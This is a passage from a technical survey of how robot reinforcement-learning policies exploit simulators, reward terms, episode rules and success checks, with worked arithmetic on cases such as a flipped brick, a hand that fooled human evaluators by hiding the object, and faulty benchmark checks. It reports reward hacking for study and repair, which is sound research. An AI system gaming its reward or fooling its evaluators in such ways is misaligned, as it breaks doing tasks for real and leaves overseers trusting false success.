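A policy can get around a partial limit on its motor. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a soft robotic fish with one motor in a simulator where thrust depends only on tail speed, which is proportional to stroke size times frequency. Halving the stroke and doubling the frequency therefore leaves the thrust unchanged. A policy that commanded the motor directly settled on a tiny, rapid flutter, which the team expected to fail in real water. Capping the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy made the strokes even smaller and more frequent. Smoothing the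 commands also pushed the frequency higher.

Maloney and colleagues instead had the policy set the size, offset and frequency of a rhythmic stroke, and capped the frequency. The policy worked on the physical fish, which came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 stationary targets. Only afterwards did the team measure the real motor, which had a position gain of 5.41 and a delay of about 14 milliseconds, compared with a gain of 800 and no delay in the simulator. The restricted policy evidently didn't need a perfect motor, although the main cause of the flutter was the model of the water.

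### Better motor models for Minitaur and ANYmal

Before massively parallel training existed, roboticists had identified idealised motors as a major cause of failed transfer. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, in the Bullet engine. Training with Bullet's default motors and no delay produced a slow walk in simulation, but the real robot fell immediately.

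Bullet's default motor chose its torque so that the joint would satisfy the PD equation at the end of the time step. A real controller can use only the current angle, so settings that were stable in simulation could make a real motor oscillate. Tan and colleagues replaced the default with a model of an electric motor, including the voltage it generates as it spins. The real robot still often sank to the ground under controllers that worked in simulation, because real torque levels off at high currents, so they added this effect to the model. To measure delay, they sent the motor a brief pulse and timed the reported movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds through the motor's own controller and typically 15 to 19 through the computer that ran the policy.

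Training in the improved simulator produced a gallop that reached 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. The team also trained 100 trotting controllers under each of three conditions and ran the best three from each on the robot. Controllers from the original simulator did badly, even when training had included random pushes. Those from the improved simulator performed about as well on the robot as in simulation. Transfer failed without either the motor model or the delay.

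Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, which makes them fairly easy to model with equations. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through gears and springs, and an earlier model of them had nearly a hundred parameters. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) instead fitted a small neural network to data from the real motors. The team recorded more than a million samples in under four minutes while the robot stepped in place and people disturbed it. The network predicts a joint's torque from its speed and its distance from the target position, both now and at two moments in the previous 20 milliseconds.

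On recordings not used for fitting, the network's average error was 0.74 Nm, compared with 3.55 Nm when assuming a perfect motor. That assumption was even less accurate on recordings of trained policies, where its error was 5.74 Nm and the network's was 0.97 Nm.

Hwangbo and colleagues then trained policies with three motor models and ran them on the robot. The policy trained with a perfect motor made the robot shake its legs violently and fall before completing a step. So did the policy trained with a hand-built model that they had tuned for over a week. With the policy trained on the network, ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation and a previous record of 1.2. This policy still used the motors' full torque and speed.

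Neither study proves that the failed policies were exploiting the motor. A policy can fall over because it was never trained with a delay, even if it gained no reward from the delay's absence. Fey and colleagues make the stronger claim. They rewarded a robot arm for throwing a ball as far as possible, and they call the use of simulator errors in such tasks reward hacking. They had no torque sensors, which Hwangbo's method requires, so they trained a second network to adjust the simulated torques until the simulated joints moved like the real ones. Compared with standard methods, this reduced the gap between simulated and real throwing distances and made the real throws go further.

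### Actions without bounds

Engineers can model a motor well and still let the policy issue absurd commands. Raffin (2025) describes an example in *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, found while investigating why almost everyone who trains walking robots on GPUs uses PPO. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the obvious alternative, reuses old experience and would therefore suit further training on a real robot. On a standard Isaac Sim task, in which the Unitree A1 robot dog follows velocity commands on flat ground, PPO learned within minutes, while SAC learned nothing and its robots thrashed about.

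The task allowed actions from −100 to 100. With a scale factor of 0.25, a policy could set a joint's target up to 1,432 degrees from its default angle. A forum post titled *Why are the action spaces infinite?* reports that the equivalent Go2 task in Isaac Lab has no action bounds.

The wide action range hardly affected PPO because it draws its first actions from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so nearly all of them lie between −3 and 3. Raffin recorded 64,000 steps from a trained PPO policy and found fewer than 0.1 per cent of actions outside the range −5 to 5. The largest was 7.2, which set a joint target about 103 degrees from the default position. PPO had used less than 5 per cent of the permitted range, though the recording doesn't show how often the targets lay beyond a joint's stops or the motors hit their limits.

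SAC squashes its random actions into the range −1 to 1 and then stretches them to fill the range the task declares. That range was so wide that SAC's first commands were scattered across hundreds of degrees, and the robots never moved sensibly enough to earn a useful reward. This was a failure to learn, not an exploit. The bad setting had gone unnoticed because PPO worked despite it and researchers kept reusing the code.

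SAC first showed signs of learning when Raffin cut the action range to 3 per cent of the original. With a larger network and less initial randomness as well, it solved the task, but it took 12 minutes, compared with 6 for PPO, and its robots tended to hold one leg in the air. In a second post, Raffin set each joint's bounds to contain the middle 95 per cent of a trained PPO policy's actions and tuned SAC automatically for speed. SAC then learned as fast as PPO on flat ground and walked without the raised leg. On rough terrain, it needed further changes to how it explored and estimated future reward.

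Raffin also removed SAC's action bounds altogether, and the actions tended to grow very large. SAC's bonus for random actions probably encouraged this. Without bounds, that bonus can always grow, and once the torque has reached its limit, an even larger command brings little extra penalty.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), Sabatini, Li and Hutter calculate the bounds from the robot's design instead of getting them from a trained PPO policy. If a joint can move r radians from its default angle before reaching a soft limit, set slightly inside the mechanical stop, the largest action in that direction is r/s. They also start with much smaller random movements, treat time limits separately from falls, and count several steps of reward at once. With PPO's original reward functions and one main set of training parameters, SAC matched PPO's reward on five four-legged robots and exceeded it on two humanoids,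 all on rough simulated terrain. SAC still took longer to train, and the Unitree G1 humanoid's high-scoring gait didn't always look natural.

### When is a large command an exploit?

Raffin's post quotes the robotics researcher Nico Bohlinger as saying that policies learn to "trick" the PD controller by setting targets beyond a joint's stop. Bohlinger also explains why this is useful, even though it looks like cheating. After a hard push, the robot needs to move its legs quickly in the right direction, and it doesn't matter whether a joint reaches a particular angle. Large targets also let the policy compensate for a poorly chosen stiffness, so engineers spend less time tuning it.

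The arithmetic supports this view. Rearranging the PD formula gives the target that produces any desired torque:

q* = q + (τ + kd·q̇)/kp.

*End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) uses this equation to convert torques from a conventional controller into targets for a policy to imitate. For the same torque, a lower stiffness requires a target further from the joint's current position. Hwangbo and colleagues gave ANYmal a stiffness of 50 Nm per radian, so its full 40 Nm required a target 0.8 radians away, and they describe the policy as deliberately using position errors to generate force. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) sets the scale factor to a quarter of the maximum torque divided by the stiffness, so an action of 4 always commands full torque from a joint at rest in its default pose.

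Engineers could make large targets unnecessary by stiffening the spring, but in a crouching test on a real humanoid, *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) found that stiffer settings raised the peak torque from 54.5 to 75.2 Nm and made the ankles oscillate more, while the average torque barely changed.

A distant target is a legitimate way to control force if the real motor can produce the same torque as the simulated one, at the same speed and at the same moment. It becomes an exploit when the reward depends on torque that the real motor can't deliver at that speed, or on reversals faster than its delay allows. A small target can be an exploit for the same reasons. The robot's own software can also reduce the torque. If it restricts targets to the joint's range, the Go2 knee in the earlier example gets 15 Nm instead of the 30 Nm that the policy was trained with.

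Bounds on commands are still worth having. Sabatini and colleagues' SAC policies matched PPO's reward even though they couldn't place a target beyond a joint's limits, so ordinary walking in simulation doesn't seem to require such targets, though recovery from hard pushes on a real robot might. Hwangbo and colleagues also argue for limits because a network with unbounded outputs can produce extreme commands when the robot gets into a position it never encountered in training.

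Bounds on targets can't correct a motor model that overstates what the motor can do, so recent work also limits the torque itself. *Booster Lab* (2026) takes its simulated torque and speed limits from measurements of a humanoid's motors. *OmniXtreme* (2026) lowers the torque limit as a joint speeds up and then subtracts friction. Isaac Lab and mjlab now include motor limits, but *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) warns that the usual simple models still allow too much torque during sustained running at top speed, when the motor needs part of its voltage to keep spinning that fast.

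## How do walking policies exploit reward terms and episode rules?

A policy trained with accurate contacts and realistic motors can still learn a bad gait, because training only improves what the reward function measures. A reward function for walking usually combines terms for following commands with penalties for rough or wasteful movement. A fault that none of these terms measures doesn't lower the policy's score. A policy can sometimes exploit the episode rules too, raising its score by ending an attempt early or prolonging it.

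### The nine terms of ANYmal's reward

At every step, Rudin and colleagues added up nine terms to score ANYmal. They multiplied each weight by the length of the step, so the weights amount to points per second. Two terms reward the robot for matching its commanded speeds, using the function

φ(x) = exp(−|x|²/0.25),

which equals 1 when the error x is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Six terms are penalties. The last term encourages longer steps, mainly because they look better.

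| Term | What it scores | Weight | Fault if weak or missing | Fault if too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | φ(speed error) | 1 | Ignores the command | Matches the speed at any cost to the hardware |
| Turning speed | φ(turning error) | 0.5 | Drifts off course | Holds its heading but neglects its speed |
| Vertical speed | −(speed)² | 4 | Bounces | Avoids climbing |
| Roll and pitch | −(rotation speed)² | 0.05 | Rocks its torso | Won't tilt to suit a slope |
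| Joint motion | −(acceleration)² − (speed)² | 0.001 | Jerks its legs | Hardly moves |
| Joint torque | −(torque)² | 0.00002 | Strains its motors | Won't push hard enough to climb |
| Change in joint targets | −(rate of change)² | 0.25 | Vibrates | Reacts too slowly to a push |
| Collisions | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 | Bumps its knees and shanks | Keeps away from obstacles |
| Time in the air | Sum over the feet of (air time − 0.5 s) | 2 | Shuffles | Holds its feet up too long |

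Rudin and colleagues didn't test the terms one at a time, so the last two columns list possible failures inferred from the formulas, not failures that the team observed.

A robot that follows its commands perfectly earns 1.5 points per second from the two tracking terms, or 30 in a 20-second episode. The penalty for moving the torso up and down at 0.5 metres per second is 4 × 0.5² = 1 point per second, as much as perfect speed tracking earns. The penalty for holding all twelve joints at 40 Nm is only 0.38 points per second. For scraping one knee along the ground, it is 0.001 points per second at the published weight, or 0.02 over the episode. A policy would therefore gain by dragging a knee if this raised its tracking reward by a tenth of a per cent.

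The tracking terms are also lenient at low speeds. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 0.1 metres per second earns 96 per cent of the speed reward. It earns 37 per cent when told to walk at 0.5 metres per second, and only 2 per cent at 1 metre per second. A narrower curve would reduce the reward for standing still, but a policy early in training, far from the right speed, would then earn almost nothing whatever it did and get little guidance on how to improve. Ha and colleagues note that roboticists like bounded functions such as φ because they keep training stable. They also report that no general rules exist for choosing the terms, so engineers tune the weights by hand.

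### Gait faults that the reward leaves free

ANYmal's policies always learned to trot, but often with a dragging leg or with the torso unreasonably high or low. These faults could persist because none of the reward function's nine terms measures torso height, and the collision term doesn't count a foot sliding over flat ground. It counts only contacts with the knees and shanks and between a foot and a vertical surface.

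The air-time term should discourage dragging, but whether it does depends on how the code applies it. If the code scores each foot when it lands, a foot that swings for 0.3 seconds loses points for falling short of half a second, while a foot that never leaves the ground loses nothing because it never lands.

Rudin and colleagues adjusted the reward weights until the policy satisfied all their constraints and worked on the physical robot. They published the final weights but not the adjustments, so we don't know which change fixed which fault. Fast training makes it practical to tune the weights this way.

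A reward function that suits one robot's body can be incomplete for another's. Cassie, a two-legged robot, learned to walk only after the team added a reward for standing on a single foot. In *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that their simulated six-legged robot often learned to neglect two of its legs. It can balance and follow speed commands on the other four, so leaving two idle reduces its reward very little.

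Li and colleagues added four reward terms that specify when each foot should swing, when it should stay planted, where it should land and how high it should rise. These terms had weights of 4, 4, 10 and 2, compared with 1 for following the commanded speed. The designers had hoped the gait would emerge from the task, but terms specifying it now made up most of the reward function. For rough terrain, Li and colleagues switched to rewarding the policy for resembling recordings of the robot's own flat-ground gait.

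Even a term aimed directly at dragging feet can leave a gap. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, trained Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, with a penalty for swinging its feet at the wrong height. For each foot the penalty is proportional to

(h − 0.09)² · √v,

where h is the foot's height in metres and v its horizontal speed. Multiplying by speed exempts feet that are standing on the ground, but it also makes low swings cheap when the robot walks slowly. The team used the square root to keep the penalty from fading too much at low speeds, and the feet still didn't rise high enough. They solved this by training a second network to estimate the height of each foot and giving the estimates to the policy. The trouble was partly missing information, which a larger penalty couldn't have supplied.

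#### Reports from Isaac Lab

These faults persist in newer simulators. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained the Unitree Go1 robot dog in Isaac Lab with 4,096 environments. Some early policies drove joints into their mechanical limits for a single time step, and others scraped the robot's calves along the ground when walking backwards.

Neither fault damages a simulated robot, and the joint-limit fault is hard to penalise because it is so brief. At 50 steps per second, a fault that lasts one step adds only a fiftieth of a second to a penalty that builds up over time. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz therefore set the weight of the joint-limit penalty to −100, against 5 for matching the commanded walking speed. They gave calf contact a weight of −1 and thigh contact −10, and penalised the force on the feet to reduce the risk of damage.

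Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's final reward function has 19 terms, with the largest positive weight on the gait rather than on following commands. The policy worked on the physical Go1, which walked up an inclined pallet and stayed on its feet through three kicks. They don't report running the faulty policies on the robot, so the damage those policies would have done is unknown.

Humanoids learning to get up from the floor show a more violent version of the same fault. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) reports that training often produces robots that slam into the ground and bounce, because they have many joints with wide ranges and powerful motors. Tight limits on the actions would prevent this but might also prevent the robot from discovering how to stand. The paper instead scales the policy's actions, which indirectly limits the torque.

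### The bicycle that rode in circles

Some reward terms describe what the designer wants, such as low torque. Others only guide the policy towards a goal that it would rarely reach by chance. Adding these guiding terms is called reward shaping, and it can create new exploits.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

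Suppose a simulated bicycle starts 1,000 metres from its goal, earning one point for every metre it moves closer and losing nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points. If the bicycle instead rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. Each lap therefore earns about 60 points and ends where it began. After 17 laps the bicycle has about 1,020 points, more than it would earn by riding to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

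Charging one point for each metre given back removes the profit, since a lap then earns 60 − 60 = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

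Here γ is the discount factor, often 0.99. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times its value.

#### Why the best policy stays the best

Adding up the discounted shaping rewards over T steps gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The last term is zero if the episode ends, because the designer sets the potential to zero there. If the episode never ends, the last term shrinks towards zero with γᵀ, as long as the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the robot's starting state.

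Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the score of every policy that starts from the same state. The best policy stays the best, and nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Under Skalse and colleagues' theorem, very few pairs of reward functions are safe from hacking. A task reward with and without potential-based shaping is one such pair, because both versions rank all policies identically. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other shaping reward of this kind is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing else about the task.

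The guarantee applies to the total reward over an episode, not to the reward at each step. With a potential of minus the distance and a discount factor of 0.99, a bicycle that stands still 1,000 metres from the goal earns 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 points per step. If it stands still for ever, its discounted total is 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000, the same as it would earn by riding to the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about loops, where individual steps can earn points but no policy can raise its total by looping.

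Those single steps may mislead a policy that is still learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example in which a simulated agent crosses a grid containing lava. Stepping into the lava ends the episode, so the potential jumps from a negative number to zero. When the agent is about 4.2 squares from the goal, that step earns 0.5 points of shaping reward, while the best step forward earns at most 0.12. Over a full episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same shaping total, so only the task's own reward favours the goal. A critic has to learn this before the policy can act on it.

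Adding a constant to the potential changes these short-term incentives. If the designer adds 1 to every state except those that end the episode, the step into the lava earns −0.5, while ordinary steps lose 0.01. Reaching the goal also loses 1 point, so the task's reward for arriving has to offset this loss.

Walking researchers have tried potential-based rewards, which Ha and colleagues describe as a way to make tuning easier. If a policy that drags its leg scores best under the original reward function, it will still score best after any potential-based shaping. To fix the dragging, the designer has to change the reward so that a different policy scores best, and Ng and colleagues' guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't apply to such a change.

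### Falling over to stop losing points

An episode that ends on a fall can make falling profitable, as it did for the invented robot dog that dropped onto its chest. Suppose every step costs 0.1 points, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and a fall ends it with a penalty of 10. Staying up for the whole episode scores

−0.1 × 1,000 = −100.

Falling on the first step scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. The penalty for falling would have to be about ten times larger to make falling the worse choice, even though it is already 100 times the per-step penalty.

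The discount factor affects whether falling scores better than staying up. With a factor of 0.99, the policy loses only 10.0 points over the 1,000 steps, because distant steps hardly count, and staying up is better by a tenth of a point. With a factor of 0.995, it loses 19.9 points, and falling is clearly better again. A designer who raises the discount factor to make the policy plan further ahead can therefore create this exploit without changing the reward function.

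With most real reward functions, falling isn't the best policy because the rewards for good walking usually exceed the penalties. But early in training, a policy can't yet follow commands, so it receives little tracking reward and large penalties for thrashing its legs. Its average reward per step can be negative even though a skilled policy's would be positive. Falling quickly then yields more total reward than any other behaviour the policy has tried, so PPO makes it more likely.

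Ji and colleagues prevented this by keeping the reward positive. They added up the rewards for tracking and foot timing to get r₊, added up all the penalties to get the negative number r₋, and combined them as

r = r₊ · exp(0.2 r₋).

Penalties shrink the reward but can't push it below zero. Perfect speed and turning earn an r₊ of 6, which penalties of −5 reduce to 2.2 and penalties of −20 reduce to 0.11. Every additional step still earns some reward, so a policy always loses reward by ending the episode early. Ji and colleagues also deducted 10 points and ended the episode if any part of the robot except its knees and feet touched the ground.

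The formula weakens the penalties when the robot moves worst. Changing them from −20 to −25 lowers the reward by only 0.07, so a thrashing robot gains little by thrashing slightly less. Nevertheless, the trained policy worked on the real Mini Cheetah, which ran at up to 3.75 metres per second.

### Standing still to stay alive

If every step earns reward, a policy can score well just by surviving. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delay the end of the task. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate this way, but it can still change which behaviour scores best.

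ANYmal's reward function contains no explicit survival bonus, but its tracking terms can act as one. Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second. A robot that stands still earns 0.37 points per second for its speed and the full 0.5 for not turning. Ignoring the other terms, it earns about 17 points in 20 seconds, more than the 15 earned by a robot that walks perfectly for 10 seconds and then falls.

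A discount factor of 0.99 favours walking, because the reward a policy loses by falling is further in the future. Even so, a policy that walks and then falls must stay up for about 1.7 seconds to earn more than it would by standing still, so a policy that falls sooner early in training does better by not walking.

*Universal Planning Networks* (2018) reports on a simulated humanoid that had to find its way around obstacles, in episodes that ended if it fell. Avoiding a fall became more important than the task, and the humanoid learned to move next to the side walls, which helped it balance, and stay upright there for the whole episode instead of following the path. The researchers solved this by explicitly rewarding it for staying upright, a method taken from earlier work.

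Ji and colleagues deliberately trained their robot to stand still when the commanded velocity was zero. They gave this command in a tenth of the training attempts and rewarded the robot in those attempts for keeping its feet on the ground. During walking, their foot-timing reward stops growing after 0.2 seconds and disappears if a foot stays up or down for more than 0.25 seconds, so the robot can't collect it by freezing or holding one leg in the air.

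Under Rudin and colleagues' reset rules, a robot that covers less than half the commanded distance starts its next episode on easier terrain, where it is more likely to learn that walking earns more reward than standing. PPO doesn't credit an action with rewards from the next episode, so a robot gains nothing by falling short to get easier terrain. However, the rule makes the training curve harder to read, because total reward can fall as a policy improves and its robots move to harder terrain. The team therefore switched the rule off when they compared training runs by reward.

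### Running out of time

Rudin and colleagues correct for the time limit by adding the critic's estimate of the missing reward, a method called bootstrapping. A robot that tracks its commands perfectly receives 1.5/50 = 0.03 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted rewards from any step onward add up to 0.03/(1 − 0.99) = 3 points. If the code treats the time limit as a fall, the total at the last step is only 0.03. With bootstrapping, it is 0.03 + 0.99 × 3 = 3, the same as at any other step.

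When training treats a time limit as a true termination, it ignores the rewards that would have followed. This makes the estimated return too low if those rewards are positive and too high if every step is penalized. A policy that doesn't observe elapsed time, like ANYmal's, can't exploit this error by waiting for the limit.

Mislabelling falls as time-outs would be easier to exploit than mislabelling time-outs as falls. The algorithm would credit a fallen robot with the reward it might have earned by walking on, so the robot would lose much less reward by falling.

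Such mistakes are easy to make because common software didn't separate the two kinds of episode ending. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues found that neither Gym, the standard interface between environments and learning algorithms, nor Stable-Baselines, a popular library, distinguished them. Many programs avoided the problem by assuming that the time limit arrives only at the end of a batch of experience. That assumption fails in massively parallel training, where one episode spans dozens of batches and robots reach their limits at different times.

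### The humanoid that slid on its hips

Episode rules can also specify part of the task. An episode usually ends when a simulated humanoid's torso drops below a minimum height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computation and helps PPO assign credit. Without the height rule, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, fall, and then incur penalties by thrashing on the floor, and those penalties would count against the good steps before the fall.

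Batra and colleagues tested what happens without the rule. Their algorithm searches for many different gaits and sorts them by the share of time that each foot spends on the ground. The humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, so its feet hardly touched the ground. The researchers had expected this to be impossible because they assumed a humanoid needs its feet to walk.

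The reward for moving forward hadn't changed, and nothing suggests that the physics was wrong. Only the height rule had required the robot to stay upright, although the designers had added it mainly to make training efficient. Whether this counts as an exploit depends on the intended task, as with the cartwheeling Half-Cheetah, and Batra and colleagues were looking for unusual ways of moving.

The choice of height rule can also matter. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) tried two with its simulated humanoid. One ended the episode when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet, and the other when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. The rules differ on uneven terrain because a robot standing upright in a dip can have its feet well below the surrounding ground. The humanoid was prone to exploiting gaps in the task description, and its results depended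 on the termination rule, the reward function and the random starting weights. Some gaits differed greatly between runs with identical settings, even though the robots learned equally fast and scored equally well.

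## How do manipulation policies earn reward without doing the task?

A walking reward usually scores how the robot moves at every step. In manipulation, the designer mostly cares about the result, such as a brick on top of another brick or a can beside a pot, so the reward often comes from a success check. This is a few lines of code that read the objects' positions from the simulator and return success or failure. Sometimes a person or a vision model judges camera images instead. Both checks cover only a small part of what happened, and many wrong motions end in a state that passes.

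### A brick turned upside down

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The policy learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone, so the team added shaping rewards for the earlier stages. The policy earned 0.125 per step for having its fingers close to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for a finished stack.

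The code counted a grasp whenever the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that only the arm could hold it there. While the team was designing the reward, one version measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. The policy learned to flip the brick over, which raised that point without a grasp. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies the point as the underside of the brick.

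Popov and colleagues show the flip in a video but don't describe the repair. Measuring height from the brick's centre would fix the problem, because the centre is equally high either way up. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller definition of success that requires the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. An arm could still meet both conditions by holding the brick in place without ever releasing it.

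Another early policy picked up the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. If this gap lasts ten steps, a policy that stacks loses 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 points, then earns 0.75 more per step than it would by holding on, so it recovers the loss within four steps. Stacking was therefore still the best policy, but a policy that let go and missed lost the grasping reward and gained nothing, so early in training, holding on earned more.

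Popov and colleagues also eliminated the intermediate rewards by starting each attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task. The policy then finished the stack often enough to learn from the stacking reward alone, within a million steps. This leaves fewer reward terms to exploit, but it requires a working controller or a human demonstrator.

### A hand that only seemed to grasp

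Also in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the handwritten reward with human judgement. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward. In a grasping task, the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand appeared to be holding it.

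A single camera makes this possible because it records direction but not distance. It draws a point at position (x, y, z), where z is the distance in front of the lens, at the image position

(x/z, y/z).

A fingertip at (0.05, 0.1, 0.5) and an object at (0.1, 0.2, 1) appear at the same place in the image, although the object is twice as far from the camera. The hand looks larger when it is closer, but a viewer can easily miss this in a bare simulated scene.

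*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna and colleagues) quotes the team's account of this case from an OpenAI blog post, which describes the policy as tricking the evaluators. Clips in which the hand covered the object won more comparisons, so the learned reward was higher for that position, and the policy needed no knowledge of the evaluators to exploit it. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth.

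Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, now often judge whether a policy has succeeded, and success must be defined just as carefully for them. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses recorded demonstrations to improve the instructions given to such a model. For a real robot covering a pot with a lid, the original instructions only named the task. The improved version requires the lid to rest stably on the pot, without tilting and without the gripper holding it.

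### Moving the table and forcing the gripper

A policy can also pass a check on an object's position by moving something else. In 2018 a user of FetchPush, an OpenAI task in which a simulated arm pushes a block to a target on a table, reported that the policy had moved the block by moving the table. The reward depended only on the distance between the block and the target. The designers had evidently assumed that the table would stay still, but the simulator let it slide. Fixing the table to the floor would remove the exploit without changing the reward.

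Ecarlat and colleagues (2015) found that a restriction on the robot itself can fail in a similar way. They used an evolutionary search to find as many ways as possible for a simulated arm to move a small cube. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to manage only clumsy pushes. The search found movements in which the arm hit the cube at the right angle to force the gripper open, after which the fingers held the cube firmly. The team discovered the trick because the arm moved the cube to far more places than they had expected.

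The search rewarded moving the cube to many places, and the arm did that. The grasp counts as an exploit only if the experiment was meant to rule out grasping. Disabling the motor commands didn't prevent grasping, because the fingers could still move when pushed.

### What scripted checks leave out

Researchers now compare manipulation policies on benchmarks with dozens or hundreds of tasks, each with its own handwritten success check. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the checks for 142 tasks in three such benchmarks. For each task, a language model compared the instruction with the check's code, proposed situations in which the check would not match the instruction, and wrote programs to create them in the unmodified simulator. A second model, without seeing the code, judged from images of the result whether the robot had followed the instruction.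 The audit found 61 faults in 49 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed all of them.

In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, the robot must place an object on a stand. The success check requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers to have received a command to open. It doesn't test the object's height or whether it touches the stand. In the audit, the robot carried a computer mouse over the stand, lifted it and received the open command. The check returned success on the next physics step, which ended the episode with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

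Song and colleagues sorted the faults by cause. A false success is an attempt that was accepted even though it didn't follow the instruction, and a false failure is one that was rejected even though it did.

| Cause | What is wrong with the check | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Omits something the instruction requires | 17 | 0 |
| Indirect signal | Reads a stand-in, such as a gripper command, instead of the physical state | 10 | 6 |
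| Loose geometry | Accepts positions too far from the right one | 10 | 0 |
| Early verdict | Returns success before the objects have settled | 3 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | Demands something the instruction doesn't mention | 0 | 15 |

One check accepted a bottle that the robot had only lifted, although the instruction was to shake it. Another accepted a stack of three blocks as it toppled. A check also wrongly rejected a stapler on its mat because it was turned by 5 degrees. False failures like this one come from the check's code, not from contact errors like those Zhou and colleagues found.

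Song and colleagues repaired the faulty checks and scored the same rollouts again. In a task where the robot must click a bell, the success rate of one policy, X-VLA, fell from 95 to 20 per cent. In one of its rollouts, the gripper stopped above the bell and never touched it, even though the team let the policy continue after the original check had passed. Another policy, π0.5, lost all its successes on this task, while LingBot-VA lost none.

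Averaging across tasks hides most of these large changes. Across all RoboTwin tasks, five policies' scores fell by only 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. On RoboDojo, where most faults were false failures, scores rose by up to 9.1 points. The rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

The repaired checks measure whether the fingers are pressing on an object instead of reading the gripper command. They match the instruction more closely and require success to last for one second. They still accepted 1,233 episodes from the benchmarks' scripted demonstrations, so the repairs didn't make the tasks impossible for a competent robot.

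The audit scored finished policies and didn't train any against a faulty check, so it shows which wrong behaviours the checks accept but not whether a policy trained on those checks would learn them. *PermVLA* (2026) makes this distinction about a cooking task whose check accepts a pot lying on its side. Its policies learned by imitating demonstrations, so the check didn't affect what they learned. In reinforcement learning, the check often becomes the reward. Opening the gripper above the stand would then earn the same reward as putting the mouse down carefully, but require less precision.

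### Pushing the can instead of grasping it

Many of the policies on these benchmarks are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers first train them to imitate demonstrations. *SimpleVLA-RL*, by Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), then trains them further with reinforcement learning in simulation, using a reward of 1 if the benchmark's check passes and 0 if it doesn't. On LIBERO-Long, a set of tasks with many steps, this raised the success rate of a policy trained on one demonstration per task from about 17 to 92 per cent.

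The method replaces PPO's critic with a comparison between attempts, known as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy makes eight attempts from the same starting scene. If R is the reward for one attempt, its advantage, which sets how strongly the update favours the actions in it, is

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The success gets an advantage of 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. Every action in the successful attempt receives the same credit, so if the robot fumbles a grasp and knocks the object into place, GRPO reinforces the fumble as strongly as it would a clean grasp.

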